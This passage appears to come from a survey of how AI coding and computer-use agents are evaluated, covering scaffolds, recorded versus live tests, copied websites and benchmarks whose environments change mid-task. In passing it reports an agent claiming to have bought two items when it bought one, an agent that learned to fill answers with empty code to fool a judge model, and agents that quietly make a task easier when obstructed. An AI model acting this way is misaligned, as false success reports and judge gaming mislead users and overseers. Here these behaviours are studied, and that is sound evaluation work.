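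*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports contrary evidence. In a comparison that held the scaffold, programming language and run length constant, agents that tested after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task. But the agents chose whether to test, and an agent close to a solution may be more likely to run a final check. The experiment that restricted tests is therefore better evidence of the effect of testing, though it covers only bug fixing.

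### Commands for viewing, searching and editing

*SWE-agent* (2024), by John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues, treated the scaffold's commands and displays as an interface to design for a language model, much as programmers' tools are designed for people. It predates current models by more than two years, but it raised many of the questions that later work has revisited.

The system, also called SWE-agent, worked on the GitHub issues in SWE-bench. Its file viewer showed 100 lines at a time and had commands for scrolling or jumping to a line. Its search commands listed matches in short form and prompted the agent to narrow its query if there were too many. The editing command replaced a range of lines and displayed the result. If an edit introduced a syntax error, the scaffold rejected it and showed the agent the error. The scaffold kept only the last five observations in full and shortened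 each older one to a single line.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues compared SWE-agent with retrieval alone, in which a search algorithm picks files that resemble the issue and the model writes a fix in one response. On the full benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of issues with retrieval and 12.5% with SWE-agent. On a subset of 300 issues, it solved 2.7% with retrieval, 11.0% as an agent with an ordinary Linux command line, and 18.0% with SWE-agent's commands. The loop accounted for somewhat more than half of the gain on this subset, and the interface for the rest. An agent run cost about twelve times as much as a retrieval answer.

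They then changed one part of the interface at a time on the same 300 problems. Without the editing command, the share solved fell from 18.0% to 10.3%. With the command but without the syntax check, it was 15.0%. Showing whole files gave 12.7% and showing only 30 lines gave 14.3%, so showing too much or too little of a file hurt performance. Keeping the agent's full history gave 15.0%.

A search tool that suits people can work badly for a model. When the agent could step through matches one by one, as people do in a text editor, it scored 12.0%, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search commands. With the step-through tool, it tended to go through every match and use up its budget.

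Newer models depend less on such help. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a study of individual components in which capable models did as well with only a command line, and at lower cost. They also tested complete products. Their simplest scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and never shortens the history. Claude Code adds tools for files, searching and editing, long instructions, and automatic summaries when the history grows. Averaged over four models and more than 400 programming tasks, the two scaffolds' success rates differed by 0.2 percentage points. The commands that helped GPT-4 Turbo so much seem to have compensated for weaknesses that later models don't have.

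### One model in several scaffolds

Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. No scaffold was best for every model. Some pairings of model and scaffold showed larger effects, in both directions. OpenCode trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, whose responses hit a length limit and were not continued, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model.

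In *LOOPSBENCH*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) found much wider gaps on longer projects. Their 112 tasks come from university courses, sequences of changes to open-source software, and successive research papers. Each task has interdependent parts, and an agent solves it only if all the tests pass at the end, including those for parts it finished early.

The benchmark reports scores "without" and "with" an outer loop. These labels can mislead, because the agent runs code and sees results in both conditions. "Without" means one continuous run. "With" means that when a run ends, the evaluation program starts a new session on the same files with an empty history, for up to three rounds by default. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 throughout their comparison of scaffolds.

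| Scaffold | Tasks solved in one run | Tasks solved with restarts | Tokens per task with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 15 | 21 | 7.9 million |
| Claude Code | 14 | 20 | 7.0 million |
| GitHub Copilot | 12 | 17 | 8.3 million |
| OpenHands | 7 | 11 | 6.8 million |
| SWE-agent | 6 | 10 | 7.2 million |
| mini-SWE-agent | 5 | 8 | 8.9 million |

Codex solved about three times as many tasks as mini-SWE-agent. Computation alone doesn't explain this, since mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens. Each combination ran only once, so the one-task gap between Codex and Claude Code isn't evidence that either is better. The instructions also differed slightly. Claude Code's included a warning not to claim success early or stop after covering part of the requirements, while mini-SWE-agent's recommended a more explicit step-by-step style. All the scaffolds shared a general instruction to finish everything,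 so these differences probably account for only a small part of the gap with mini-SWE-agent.

Length may explain why scaffolds mattered more here than in Liu and Han's tests. A bug fix often fits in a model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, but a project with dozens of connected parts may not. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of a scaffold with the window limited to 20,480 tokens. One supplied the whole conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The same model completely solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. The study tested the shortening and the interventions together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

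The scaffold can greatly affect how many tokens an agent uses, even when it hardly affects success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 52.1% in one scaffold and 57.8% in another. The lower-scoring scaffold used 65 times as many input tokens. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, but Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in a scaffold called Pi.

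### The same budget spent on fresh attempts

An agent that writes, tests and revises a program five times uses far more computation than a model that answers once. A researcher could instead use that computation to generate many separate answers and keep one that works. If that did equally well, the loop's benefit would come from extra attempts rather than from seeing results. Most of the experiments above can't settle this because they didn't allow both arrangements the same amount of computation.

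In the finite-element results, five of the six models were more likely to produce at least one correct answer in three single responses than in one SimpleAgent run. For Claude Opus 5, the chances were 91% with three responses and 86% with one run. DeepSeek V4 Flash was the exception, at 49% and 66%. The comparison is rough because it does not hold costs equal, and it favours the single responses by assuming that somebody can tell which of the three is right, which is hard without the hidden tests. When Hamdi and colleagues asked the 15 models to write tests, between 35% and 83% of the tests, depending on the model, accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones.

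Studies that control the budget disagree, and model size seems to be one reason. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) found that running code and revising it raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 47% to 57% on HumanEval, but did not compare methods at an equal budget. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) made that comparison with small models and found that fresh attempts did at least as well as repairs and used fewer tokens. Models given their failed program tended to write it again, which resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed in running-total tasks.

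Stronger models make better use of their failed attempts. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared repairing failed code with making fresh attempts on HumanEval for four models. Repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, and it matched or beat fresh attempts for every model except the smallest, which had 8 billion parameters.

A model may also need to know a programming language fairly well before it can use feedback to improve its code. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) tested models on speeding up small programs for graphics processors. With the same budget, revising with feedback beat sampling in parallel. But correctness improved over successive rounds mainly in CUDA, a widely used language, and feedback made results less stable in a much rarer one.

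*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) raises a different doubt, about whether the content of the feedback matters. Models wrote programs that act as control policies, and the researchers reset the scene after each failure. Retries with guidance recovered 85% of 252 failures within five attempts, compared with 68% for fresh attempts. The advantage remained when both had the same number of tokens. But guidance written for a different type of failure recovered 86%, and so did a fixed text. The gain evidently came from useful general advice rather than a diagnosis of what had gone wrong.

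LoopsBench compares these approaches on much longer tasks, though not at equal cost. GPT-5.5 in Codex solved 16 of the 112 tasks in one continuous run and 24 when it could be restarted on the same files. Counting a task as solved if any of three complete attempts succeeded, with restarts included in each, raised the total only to 26. Continuing from existing work therefore added eight tasks, while starting over added two. The last two were harder to gain because the easier tasks had already been solved, but the result suggests that the benefit of fresh attempts diminishes quickly on large projects.

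For the shared office folder, each fresh attempt would need its own copy of the files, and the live folder may have changed by the time someone applies the best result.

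## Tests on recorded sessions and tests on live systems

Testing an agent in a working environment is slow, and somebody has to undo its changes before the next attempt. Many researchers therefore test models on recordings of people using computers. Each recording contains the person's actions and the screen or web page as it was before each action. The researchers show a model the task, the earlier actions and one saved screen, ask for the next action, and compare the answer with what the person did. Researchers call this an offline test. In an online or live test, the agent's actions run in a working environment, such as a public website, a copy of one, or a virtual machine.

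### A recording with three steps

Suppose a recorder runs while a colleague who knows about the background program uses a file manager to archive the old spreadsheets. The colleague sorts the folder by date, selects the sixty old spreadsheets but not sync.log, and clicks "Compress". A researcher then gives a model the same task, one saved screen at a time.

1. The model sees the unsorted folder and types a date into the search box to list only old files. This would work, but the checker marks it wrong because the colleague clicked a column heading.
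2. The model sees the sorted folder, although it never sorted anything. It selects all sixty-one old files, including the log, and the checker correctly marks this wrong.
3. The model sees the sixty spreadsheets that the colleague selected and clicks "Compress". The checker marks this right, although the same click on a working folder would have archived the log too.

The model scores one step out of three. One of the two steps marked wrong was a valid alternative, and its only success depended on the colleague's selection. If the model had chosen the right sixty files at the second step, it would have done the job correctly on a real folder but still failed the recorded task, because a task usually counts only if every step matches.

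### The same tasks tested both ways

In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) measured the difference between recorded and live tests on 90 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded sessions on 137 websites. Their agent, SeeAct, gave screenshots to GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. They compared it with GPT-4 working from the text of the page and with FLAN-T5-XL, a much smaller model they had trained on Mind2Web recordings.

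| Agent | Live websites | Recorded, every step right | Recorded, one wrong step allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, with a person locating the buttons | 51.1% | 13.3% | 27.8% |
| SeeAct | 37.8% | 3.3% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4 | 13.3% | 1.1% | 12.2% |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 8.9% | 4.4% | 24.4% |

SeeAct completed 34 tasks on live websites but matched every recorded step on only three. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a recording shows only one of the many valid ways to do a task.

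Tests on recordings also favoured the small model, FLAN-T5-XL. It matched 39% to 54% of individual steps, depending on the set of tasks, while GPT-4 matched 27% to 32%. On live websites, GPT-4 completed twelve tasks and FLAN-T5-XL completed eight. A difference of four tasks is too small to establish that GPT-4 was better, but FLAN-T5-XL's large lead in matching steps gave it no visible advantage on the live sites.

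Recorded tests can also be too lenient. FLAN-T5-XL passed eight live tasks, but it passed 22 recorded tasks when one wrong step was allowed. This is probably because the next saved page puts a model back on the person's route after a mistake, while a live agent has to find its own way back. The bounds on imitation learning describe this problem of recovering from mistakes.

In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) found a similar reversal on 40 Mind2Web tasks. For their live test, they marked "key nodes", points that every route to the goal has to pass. For example, someone looking for top-rated upcoming adventure films on a review site can start from the home page or a search engine, and can filter and sort in either order, but every route includes the page of upcoming films, the adventure filter and the sorting. The checker gives credit for each key node the agent reaches, which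 it detects mostly by inspecting the page's address.

MindAct, a model trained on the recordings, matched 44% of recorded steps, ahead of GPT-4 at 28% and GPT-3.5 at 16%. In live tests, it reached 26% of the key nodes, behind GPT-4 at 41% and GPT-3.5 at 35%. MindAct completed three live tasks and the other two models completed four each, a difference too small to rank them.

This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two studies tested nearly the same kind of model. FLAN-T5-XL in the SeeAct study used MindAct's method and the same collection of recordings. The websites had also changed in the year since the recordings came out, which may have hurt MindAct's results more than those of models that had not trained on the old pages.

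*UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared three agents on Chinese phone apps, all of them trained on this kind of work. Each agent did better on live apps than on recorded sessions, and their ranking was the same in both tests.

| Agent | Recorded steps matched | Recorded tasks matched | Live tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
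| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

The recorded tasks averaged five steps. Raising each agent's step score to the fifth power gives 28%, 39% and 42%, close to the figures in the second column. The formula p^H describes the recorded test fairly well because one mismatch fails the task. Zeng and colleagues attribute the higher live scores to the agents' ability to go back and correct mistakes. Some of the increase may also come from two changes they made for the live test. They dropped 23 of the 109 tasks, mainly because of trouble with automatic logins, and had GPT-4o judge success instead of comparing actions.

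### Accepting several correct actions

Listing more than one correct action is an obvious remedy for the rejected search box. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this by hand in *OPENCUA* for every step of 100 recorded tasks on Windows and macOS. A click counts as correct if it lands inside a marked box, typed text counts if it is close enough to the expected text, and the agent has to stop at exactly the right step.

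Wang and colleagues report that agents that score higher on this test also tend to succeed more often in live runs on OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, when they have at most 15 steps.

| Agent | Recorded steps matched | Live success, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
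| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |

The recorded test clearly separates the two general-purpose Qwen models from the specialised agents. It is less useful for choosing among agents of similar strength, since OpenCUA-7B and OpenAI's agent rank in the opposite order on the live test. Wang and colleagues note that the OpenCUA models had trained on similar recordings with the same set of actions, which raised their recorded scores. Small gaps in recorded scores can also hide large differences in live performance. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and OpenAI's agent score six points apart on recordings, but OpenAI's agent succeeds about six times as often on the live test.

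The 15-step limit makes the two tests more alike because it leaves little room for recovering from errors. With 50 steps, the score of OpenAI's agent rises to 31.3% and that of OpenCUA-7B to 28.1%. A recorded test can't measure what an agent does with those extra steps.

### When matching steps predicts success

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, proved a theorem about how the two kinds of score relate. For an agent with policy π, it gives a minimum for live success:

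J(π) ≥ 1 − H · C(π) · (1 − M(π) − η(π))

- J(π) is the probability that the agent completes a task live.
- H is the maximum number of steps.
- M(π) is the recorded score, the average probability of choosing the person's action in a recorded situation.
- η(π) is the average probability of choosing some other valid action in a recorded situation. The recorded test gives no credit for these.
- C(π) measures how differently the agent and the recordings are distributed over situations. For each situation and step number, divide the probability that the live agent is in that situation at that step by the situation's share of the recordings. C(π) is the largest of these ratios.

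The bracketed term is the chance of an invalid action in an average recorded situation. Multiplying it by C(π) gives an upper bound on this chance at any one live step, and multiplying the result by H adds up the risk over all the steps.

Two models can have the same guarantee but very different scores on a recorded test. Suppose one model chooses the person's action 90% of the time and another valid action 5% of the time, while a second model chooses them 80% and 15% of the time. Both make invalid choices 5% of the time, but the second model scores ten points lower. Listing several correct actions, as Wang and colleagues did, adds part of η(π), the rate of other valid actions, to the score.

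The other difficulty, C(π), is harder to remove. In the three-step recording, each situation makes up a third of the data, but a live agent always starts in the first one. C(π) is therefore at least 3, even for an agent that copies the colleague exactly. If 2% of its actions are invalid, the theorem guarantees success in at least 82% of attempts. For a 15-step task in which every situation is different, C(π) is at least 15, and the same 2% gives a minimum below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. It is therefore more useful for explaining why scores diverge than for predicting live success.

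The theorem also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agent never reaches a situation missing from the recordings. If the agent types a date into the search box, it gets a filtered list that the colleague never saw, so the theorem covers that route only if another recording includes it. The second is that every failed attempt contains at least one invalid action. Outside events can break this assumption, because they can make an attempt fail even when every action was valid given what the agent saw.

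Most of these difficulties disappear for a standalone output with one correct answer. H is 1, η(π) is zero, and there are no later situations for the model to reach. A score on saved problems is then much better evidence of how the model will do on similar new ones.

Yang and colleagues use the theorem to argue for a cautious training method, which rewards a model for matching recorded actions but penalises it for straying far from how it behaved after an initial round of imitation. Under some further conditions, this limits both C(π) and η(π), which makes the recorded score a more reliable guide. The penalty probably also discourages good sequences of actions that nobody recorded.

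Their results show both the uses and the limits of scores on recorded sessions. The recorded test below is a corrected part of AndroidControl, a collection of phone sessions in which they found errors in roughly 20% of the labels. The live test, AndroidWorld, runs in working Android apps. UGround is a separate model that locates a button on the screen from GPT's description.

| Agent | Recorded steps matched | Live tasks completed |
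|---|---|---|
| GUI-Libra-8B | 64.3% | 42.6% |
| GUI-Libra-4B | 62.3% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5 with UGround | 61.3% | 48.7% |
| GUI-Libra-7B | 59.3% | 29.6% |
| GUI-Libra-3B | 57.3% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o with UGround | 57.0% | 42.6% |

Among the four GUI-Libra models, a model with a higher recorded score never has a lower live score. This relationship does not hold across different kinds of agent. GUI-Libra-3B and GPT-4o have almost the same recorded score, but GPT-4o completes far more live tasks. The GUI-Libra models were trained partly on AndroidControl recordings, so this repeats the pattern of the 2024 studies, even with the labels corrected. A recorded test seems reasonable for comparing versions of one model during development, but risky for choosing between models with different training.

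### The trouble with public websites

Public websites are the most realistic place to test a web agent, but testing on them takes a lot of human work. In the SeeAct study, a person watched every run to stop the agent from placing orders or changing profiles, and judged whether it had succeeded. The researchers used only tasks that needed no login, updated the dates in tasks such as booking flights, and replaced tasks that no longer worked.

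Such tasks also go out of date. When Pan and colleagues checked 780 Mind2Web tasks about a year after their release, 96 were no longer possible. They discarded another 142 because the instructions were ambiguous or the key nodes were unclear, and kept 542. Over the next three months, they had to repair 18 of those. Results also varied with the browser and the country the agent connected from. If nobody notices that a site has changed, the checker can score agents incorrectly.

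Xue and colleagues accepted these drawbacks in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 public websites. They concluded that earlier scores had made web agents look better than they were. Several newer agents did no better than SeeAct, which was by then more than a year old. The earlier scores were too high partly because the tasks were too easy. On WebVoyager, a popular live benchmark, a simple agent that relied on web search could solve about half the tasks.

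Success is still hard to judge on a site whose database the researchers can't inspect. The GUI-Libra study used two language models as judges on Online-Mind2Web. The success rate for GPT-4o with UGround was 18.7% according to one judge and 30.0% according to the other. That 11.3-point gap is much larger than many of the differences between agents. ScaleCUA-7B, for example, scored 1.3 points above GUI-Libra-7B on copied websites and 1.8 points below it on live ones. Yang and colleagues see this as a sign that their GUI-Libra models cope better with real websites, but differences this small are weak evidence.

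### Testing on copies

Many benchmarks use copies of websites instead of the public sites. Running WebArena's copies takes more than 100 gigabytes of disk space. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) provides copies that its developers host, so others need only a browser. It includes 112 tasks on imitations of 11 popular services, including Amazon, Gmail and Airbnb.

Each copy keeps its state in the agent's own browser. Opening one special address resets this state, and opening another lists every change since the start. For tasks such as making a booking, the checker compares these changes with the expected ones. For questions, a language model judges the written answer. The agent can buy things without spending money, and every agent starts from the same state.

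The copies also expose mistakes that recordings hide. In one task, an agent had to buy two items but clicked the wrong button and added only one to the cart. It then checked out and finished as if it had bought both, although the screen showed only one item in the cart. A recorded test would have restored the second item before the next step. In Garg and colleagues' standard scaffold, the best language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41% of the tasks. People given three minutes per task completed 96%, so the tasks were reasonable.

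To make runs repeatable, Garg and colleagues fixed the prices, availability, messages, dates and time zones in their copies of websites. They also logged the agent in beforehand and removed the CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. A high score on the copies therefore does not show whether an agent could get into the real service or handle a page that had recently changed.

Researchers can put some difficulties back through settings, such as slow responses or a ride-booking service that fails to find a driver. They can then repeat a rare failure on demand, which they can't do on a public website. But they choose these conditions before the run, and each agent has its own copy of the shop, so no other customer can buy the last item while the agent is deciding.

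## Experiments in environments that change during the task

Gaia2, a benchmark published by Froger and colleagues at Meta in February 2026, simulates a smartphone on which other people interfere with the agent's work. Emails arrive, friends reply and taxi drivers cancel while the agent is busy, and the phone's clock keeps running while the model generates its response.

### A phone with its own schedule

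The phone has twelve apps, including email, two messaging apps, a calendar, a shop and a taxi service. The agent uses them through 101 text commands instead of a screen. There are ten versions of the phone, each with a different fictional owner and at least 400,000 tokens of messages, contacts, appointments and other records, so the agent usually has to search before it can act.

People wrote 800 tasks for these phones. They also wrote the events that interrupt each task, and scheduled each event for a fixed time or a set delay after another event. For example, a friend's message might arrive one minute after the start, or only after the agent has written to that friend.

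A notification setting controls which events the agent is told about. At the default level, the phone announces new emails and messages, cancelled orders and rides, and calendar changes by other people. It doesn't announce new products in the shop or new flats to rent. The DynaWeave paper calls the announced events loud and the others silent. Some tasks can depend on a silent event. The guidelines for task writers give the example of buying red running shoes as soon as the shop has them in size 6 for less than $100. At the default setting, an agent with this task has to keep checking the shop.

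Even an event that triggers a notification can reach the model too late. The scaffold runs a ReAct-style loop and passes on new notifications just before each call to the model. If an email arrives while the model is generating an action, the model receives it only after that action has run, so the action can be out of date when it runs.

In one scenario, the phone's owner asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from their mother. The agent looks through the messages, writes to the mother in the chat app and tells the owner it has asked. The simulation pauses while the checker examines this first part. The owner then asks the agent to pass the password on to their father as soon as it arrives. The agent looks for the answer in the chat app, where it asked, but a scheduled event delivers the mother's reply by email. The notification appears in the model's context before its next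 step, so the agent stops searching the chats, opens the email, sends the password to the father and reports to the owner. At the lowest notification setting, an agent that kept looking in the chat app would never find the password.

### A reference for every change

Each Gaia2 task comes with a reference, the shortest list of changes that completes the task. The checker compares every change the agent made with this list instead of checking the final state. It ignores commands that only read data, so extra searches don't count against the agent.

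The checker first counts how often the agent used each command that changes something, and these counts must match the reference. It then matches the actions one by one. Details such as which email the agent answered must be identical, while a language model compares free text, such as the wording of a message. The agent can do independent actions in any order, but an action that depends on another must come after it. For example, the agent must ask for the password before forwarding it. If the reference sets a delay for an action, the agent can be at most 25 seconds late. In a task with several parts, the next part starts only if the checker has passed the previous one.

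To validate the checker, people labelled 450 attempts with the correct verdict. The checker's verdicts matched the labels on 98% of the attempts, and 99% of the attempts it passed were labelled as passes. For comparison, Froger and colleagues gave a language model the agent's actions and all the criteria at once and asked it for a verdict. Its verdicts matched the labels on only 72% of the attempts, and 53% of the attempts it passed were labelled as passes. Both methods used Llama 3.3 70B, so the improvement came from splitting one large judgment into many small comparisons.

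This is good evidence that the checker applies its rules correctly, but it doesn't show that every reasonable solution passes. If the reference sends the password through the chat app and the agent uses the other messaging app, the agent fails even though the father gets the password. An agent also fails if it puts an appointment on the wrong day and then moves it, because it makes more changes than the reference. Froger and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a final-state check can't distinguish an agent that got it right the first time from one that corrected itself. But Gaia2 therefore gives no credit for repairing a wrong change, the ability that the formal models describe with r. Its scores probably understate how often agents would leave the phone as its owner wanted.

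The language model inside the checker was also a weak point. When Froger and colleagues used the checker to reward an agent during training, the agent learned to fill its answers with long fragments of code. These contained no information, but the language model accepted them. Adding a check on message style solved the problem.

### What the clock costs

The table gives success rates for five groups of 160 tasks. Execution tasks require many changes in the right order, and search tasks require finding an answer spread over several apps. Ambiguity tasks contain an unclear or impossible request that the agent should report. Adaptability tasks require responding to a consequence of the agent's own earlier action, such as a friend's reply suggesting a different time. Time tasks require acting at a certain moment, and none lasts longer than five minutes. Froger and colleagues tested the 2025 models,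 and Yang and colleagues reported the scores of the 2026 models in their DynaWeave paper in October.

| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning (2025) | 69.2% | 79.6% | 51.9% | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning (2025) | 52.7% | 64.2% | 39.6% | 30.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning (2025) | 31.9% | 26.2% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 5.2% |
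| Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) | 57.9% | 59.8% | 24.2% | 38.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 39.2% | 57.7% | 18.1% | 17.5% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 79.4% | 96.2% | 46.9% | 55.0% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 78.6% | 92.8% | 40.6% | 45.9% | 2.1% |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 71.2% | 83.8% | 39.4% | 56.9% | 1.2% |

More reasoning helped GPT-5 with everything except the timed tasks, where its score fell from 5.2% to zero. To measure the effect of slowness, Froger and colleagues reran the timed tasks without counting the time the models spent generating text. GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. Only the timing had changed, so generation time explains GPT-5's gain, and the tasks it still failed must have been hard for other reasons.

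The newer models are much better at search and clearly better at adapting, but no better at acting on time. The highest time score in either paper is 8.5%, for Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Yang and colleagues don't report results without the thinking delay, so it isn't clear how much of GPT-5.5's failure is due to slowness.

Sending several commands at once made GPT-5 with low reasoning 207 seconds faster on average on the timed tasks. Its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%, while Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 9.5%. Both score changes are small enough to be chance. Froger and colleagues propose that agents answer quickly in routine situations and reason at length only when they need to, but they did not test this.

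### The same task with and without change

GPT-5 scored 69% on execution and 40% on adaptability, but the changing environment may not explain all of this drop, because the two groups contain different tasks. In an adaptability task, the agent has to complete a request, report to the owner and then handle an outside event, and it fails if it gets either half wrong. If it had a 69% chance on each half and the halves were independent, it would succeed 48% of the time even if the event caused no difficulty. Claude 4 Sonnet also scored lower on ambiguity than on adaptability, so a group of tasks can be hard for reasons that have little to do with outside events.

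To measure the effect of change, researchers have to give agents the same task with and without it. Gaia2 does this in an additional test that reuses 160 of its tasks and adds random command failures, altered command formats and irrelevant events such as spam. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded on 31% of the tasks without this noise, 35% with a little, 24% at the standard level and 8% at the highest. Command failures and outside events increase together, so the test can't separate their effects.

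*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) makes a more controlled comparison. Its agents plan trips using commands that each have a price, and they have to find the cheapest sequence. Some commands bundle several steps and cost slightly more or less than the separate steps would. Four kinds of event can change the task while the agent is working. The agent is notified when a command stops working or the traveller's preferences change, but not when prices change or some of the bundled commands disappear. The researchers kept the starting prices the same with and without events, and timed the events so that every agent on the cheapest path would meet the same ones.

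On five-step tasks without events, GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence 95.5% of the time. Price changes lowered this rate by around 20 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40. Losing a command changed the best plan more than new prices did, but lowered these two models' rates by only 5 to 10 points. Qian and colleagues conclude that unannounced changes are harder because the agent has to notice them first. That is plausible, but new prices also require new calculations, and the unannounced removal of bundled commands had no consistent effect. With fewer commands, the agent also had fewer sequences to compare.

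Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, give stronger evidence that it matters whether a failure produces an error message. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, makes commands fail in four ways. The fault is either temporary or permanent, and the command returns either an error message or a wrong result with no sign of failure. Yang and colleagues report these success rates.

| Fault | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-4o |
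|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 69.8% | 59.3% |
| Error message, temporary | 67.3% | 68.0% | 47.0% |
| Error message, permanent | 26.8% | 34.8% | 33.5% |
| Wrong result, temporary | 16.8% | 12.0% | 9.3% |
| Wrong result, permanent | 14.0% | 9.8% | 11.5% |

An agent can overcome a temporary fault by repeating the command. GPT-5.5 evidently does this when it sees an error message, since its success rate hardly falls. When the fault instead produces a wrong result that looks normal, its success rate falls to 17%, although repeating the command would presumably have worked just as well. Zhu and colleagues found that larger models recover from faults better, but that this ability improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than the general ability to carry out tasks.

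### News that calls for no action

An agent can also overreact to new information. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou et al., 2026) studies this with agents that keep working while their subagents prepare reports. By the time a report arrives, it may be out of date, contradict another report or repeat one that the agent has already used. In one task, an older offer arrives after the agent has agreed to buy a cart for $42 and saved the agreement, and the agent should leave the agreement unchanged.

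Subagents' reports normally arrive at unpredictable moments, which makes runs hard to compare. Zeng and colleagues therefore hold each report back until the task has reached a chosen stage, such as when a certain file exists. Their 200 tasks come from five existing benchmarks, including Gaia2 and OSWorld. Each of nine models did every task three times with reports arriving one by one and three times with all of them arriving together at the end. Average success was 26.0% with separate reports and 29.7% with a single batch. The subagents redid their work in each run, so the reports differed between the two conditions. However, all nine models did worse with separate reports, which would be unlikely by chance.

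This difference of 3.7 points is small compared with the models' trouble with the reports themselves. Zeng and colleagues scored each response from 0 to 100, with half the weight on the final result and half on the process. The process score covers whether the agent changed what it had to, kept what was still valid, avoided forbidden changes and repeated the necessary checks. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 45. The researchers also ran reference solutions for three of the models, and these scored 96 to 99. Models did worst with duplicate reports, averaging 9, and with failed subagents, averaging 12. Some of these low scores came from agents that finished before the report arrived and so got zero without seeing it.

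Telling the agent to rebuild its remaining plan after every report raised the scores of three models by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and required 7% to 10% more model calls. Replanning is also the wrong response to a duplicate report, since the old plan is still good.

Change is slower in *ClawMark* (2026), by Meng, Du and colleagues, a benchmark of office work that continues over several simulated days. Outside changes happen between the agent's turns, so an agent can find them all by checking the environment at the start of every turn. A fixed set of rules scores the state of the simulated services after each turn. The benchmark can test whether an agent checks for changes, but not whether an action becomes outdated while the agent is carrying it out.

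### A changed task and a changed plan

Writing such events and checkers by hand is slow, so DynaWeave uses language models to write them for existing static tasks. The changes come from three sources: the user may revise the request, the environment may change (another guest takes the last hotel room), or news may arrive from outside (a typhoon warning for the destination).

For each event, the system specifies what changes, what triggers the event and how much the agent is told about it. An event can follow a certain action, happen at a set time on the simulated clock or occur at random, with a fixed seed so that others can repeat the run. Triggering an event just after an action is especially useful for tests. For example, the last available room can be taken right after the agent sees that it is free.

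The checker also has to change, but only if the task has changed. Suppose a user asks for a meeting at 15:30 and later moves it to 16:00. The old checker would reject the correct booking, and a checker without a time rule would accept a booking at noon. DynaWeave replaces 15:30 with 16:00 and keeps the other requirements. If the meeting room becomes unavailable instead, the user still wants 15:30. The agent needs a different plan, such as booking another room, but it doesn't have permission to move the meeting.

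The same distinction applies to the shared folder. If the cut-off changes to 120 days, the task has changed, and archiving a 100-day-old spreadsheet becomes a mistake. If the agent finds that a program has a file open, it has to change its plan, but the person still wants the same thing. An agent that confuses a change of plan with a change of task may give itself an easier task whenever it meets an obstacle. A checker can make the opposite mistake by dismissing every obstacle as an excuse.

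DynaWeave revises a requirement only if the relevant event happened during the run. Before it accepts a new checker, it confirms that the checker agrees with the original when all events are turned off. In a stricter version of the test, the checker must reject a solution that ignores the event and accept one that adapts to it. This also removes events that make no difference, since a solution that ignores them would still work.

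### Learning from interrupted work

Yang and colleagues used the system to produce 2,095 scenarios with 3,414 events in 36 environments, ranging from healthcare to banking. They ran a model with 35 billion parameters on these scenarios and used behaviour cloning to train three smaller models on its successful trajectories, which include responses to outside events. The table shows the smaller models' success rates, before and after training, on benchmarks that were not used in training.

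| Model | CostBench | ToolMaze, no faults | ToolMaze, with faults | Gaia2 adaptability | Gaia2 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 3.0% → 70.3% | 42.5% → 53.3% | 12.1% → 22.2% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
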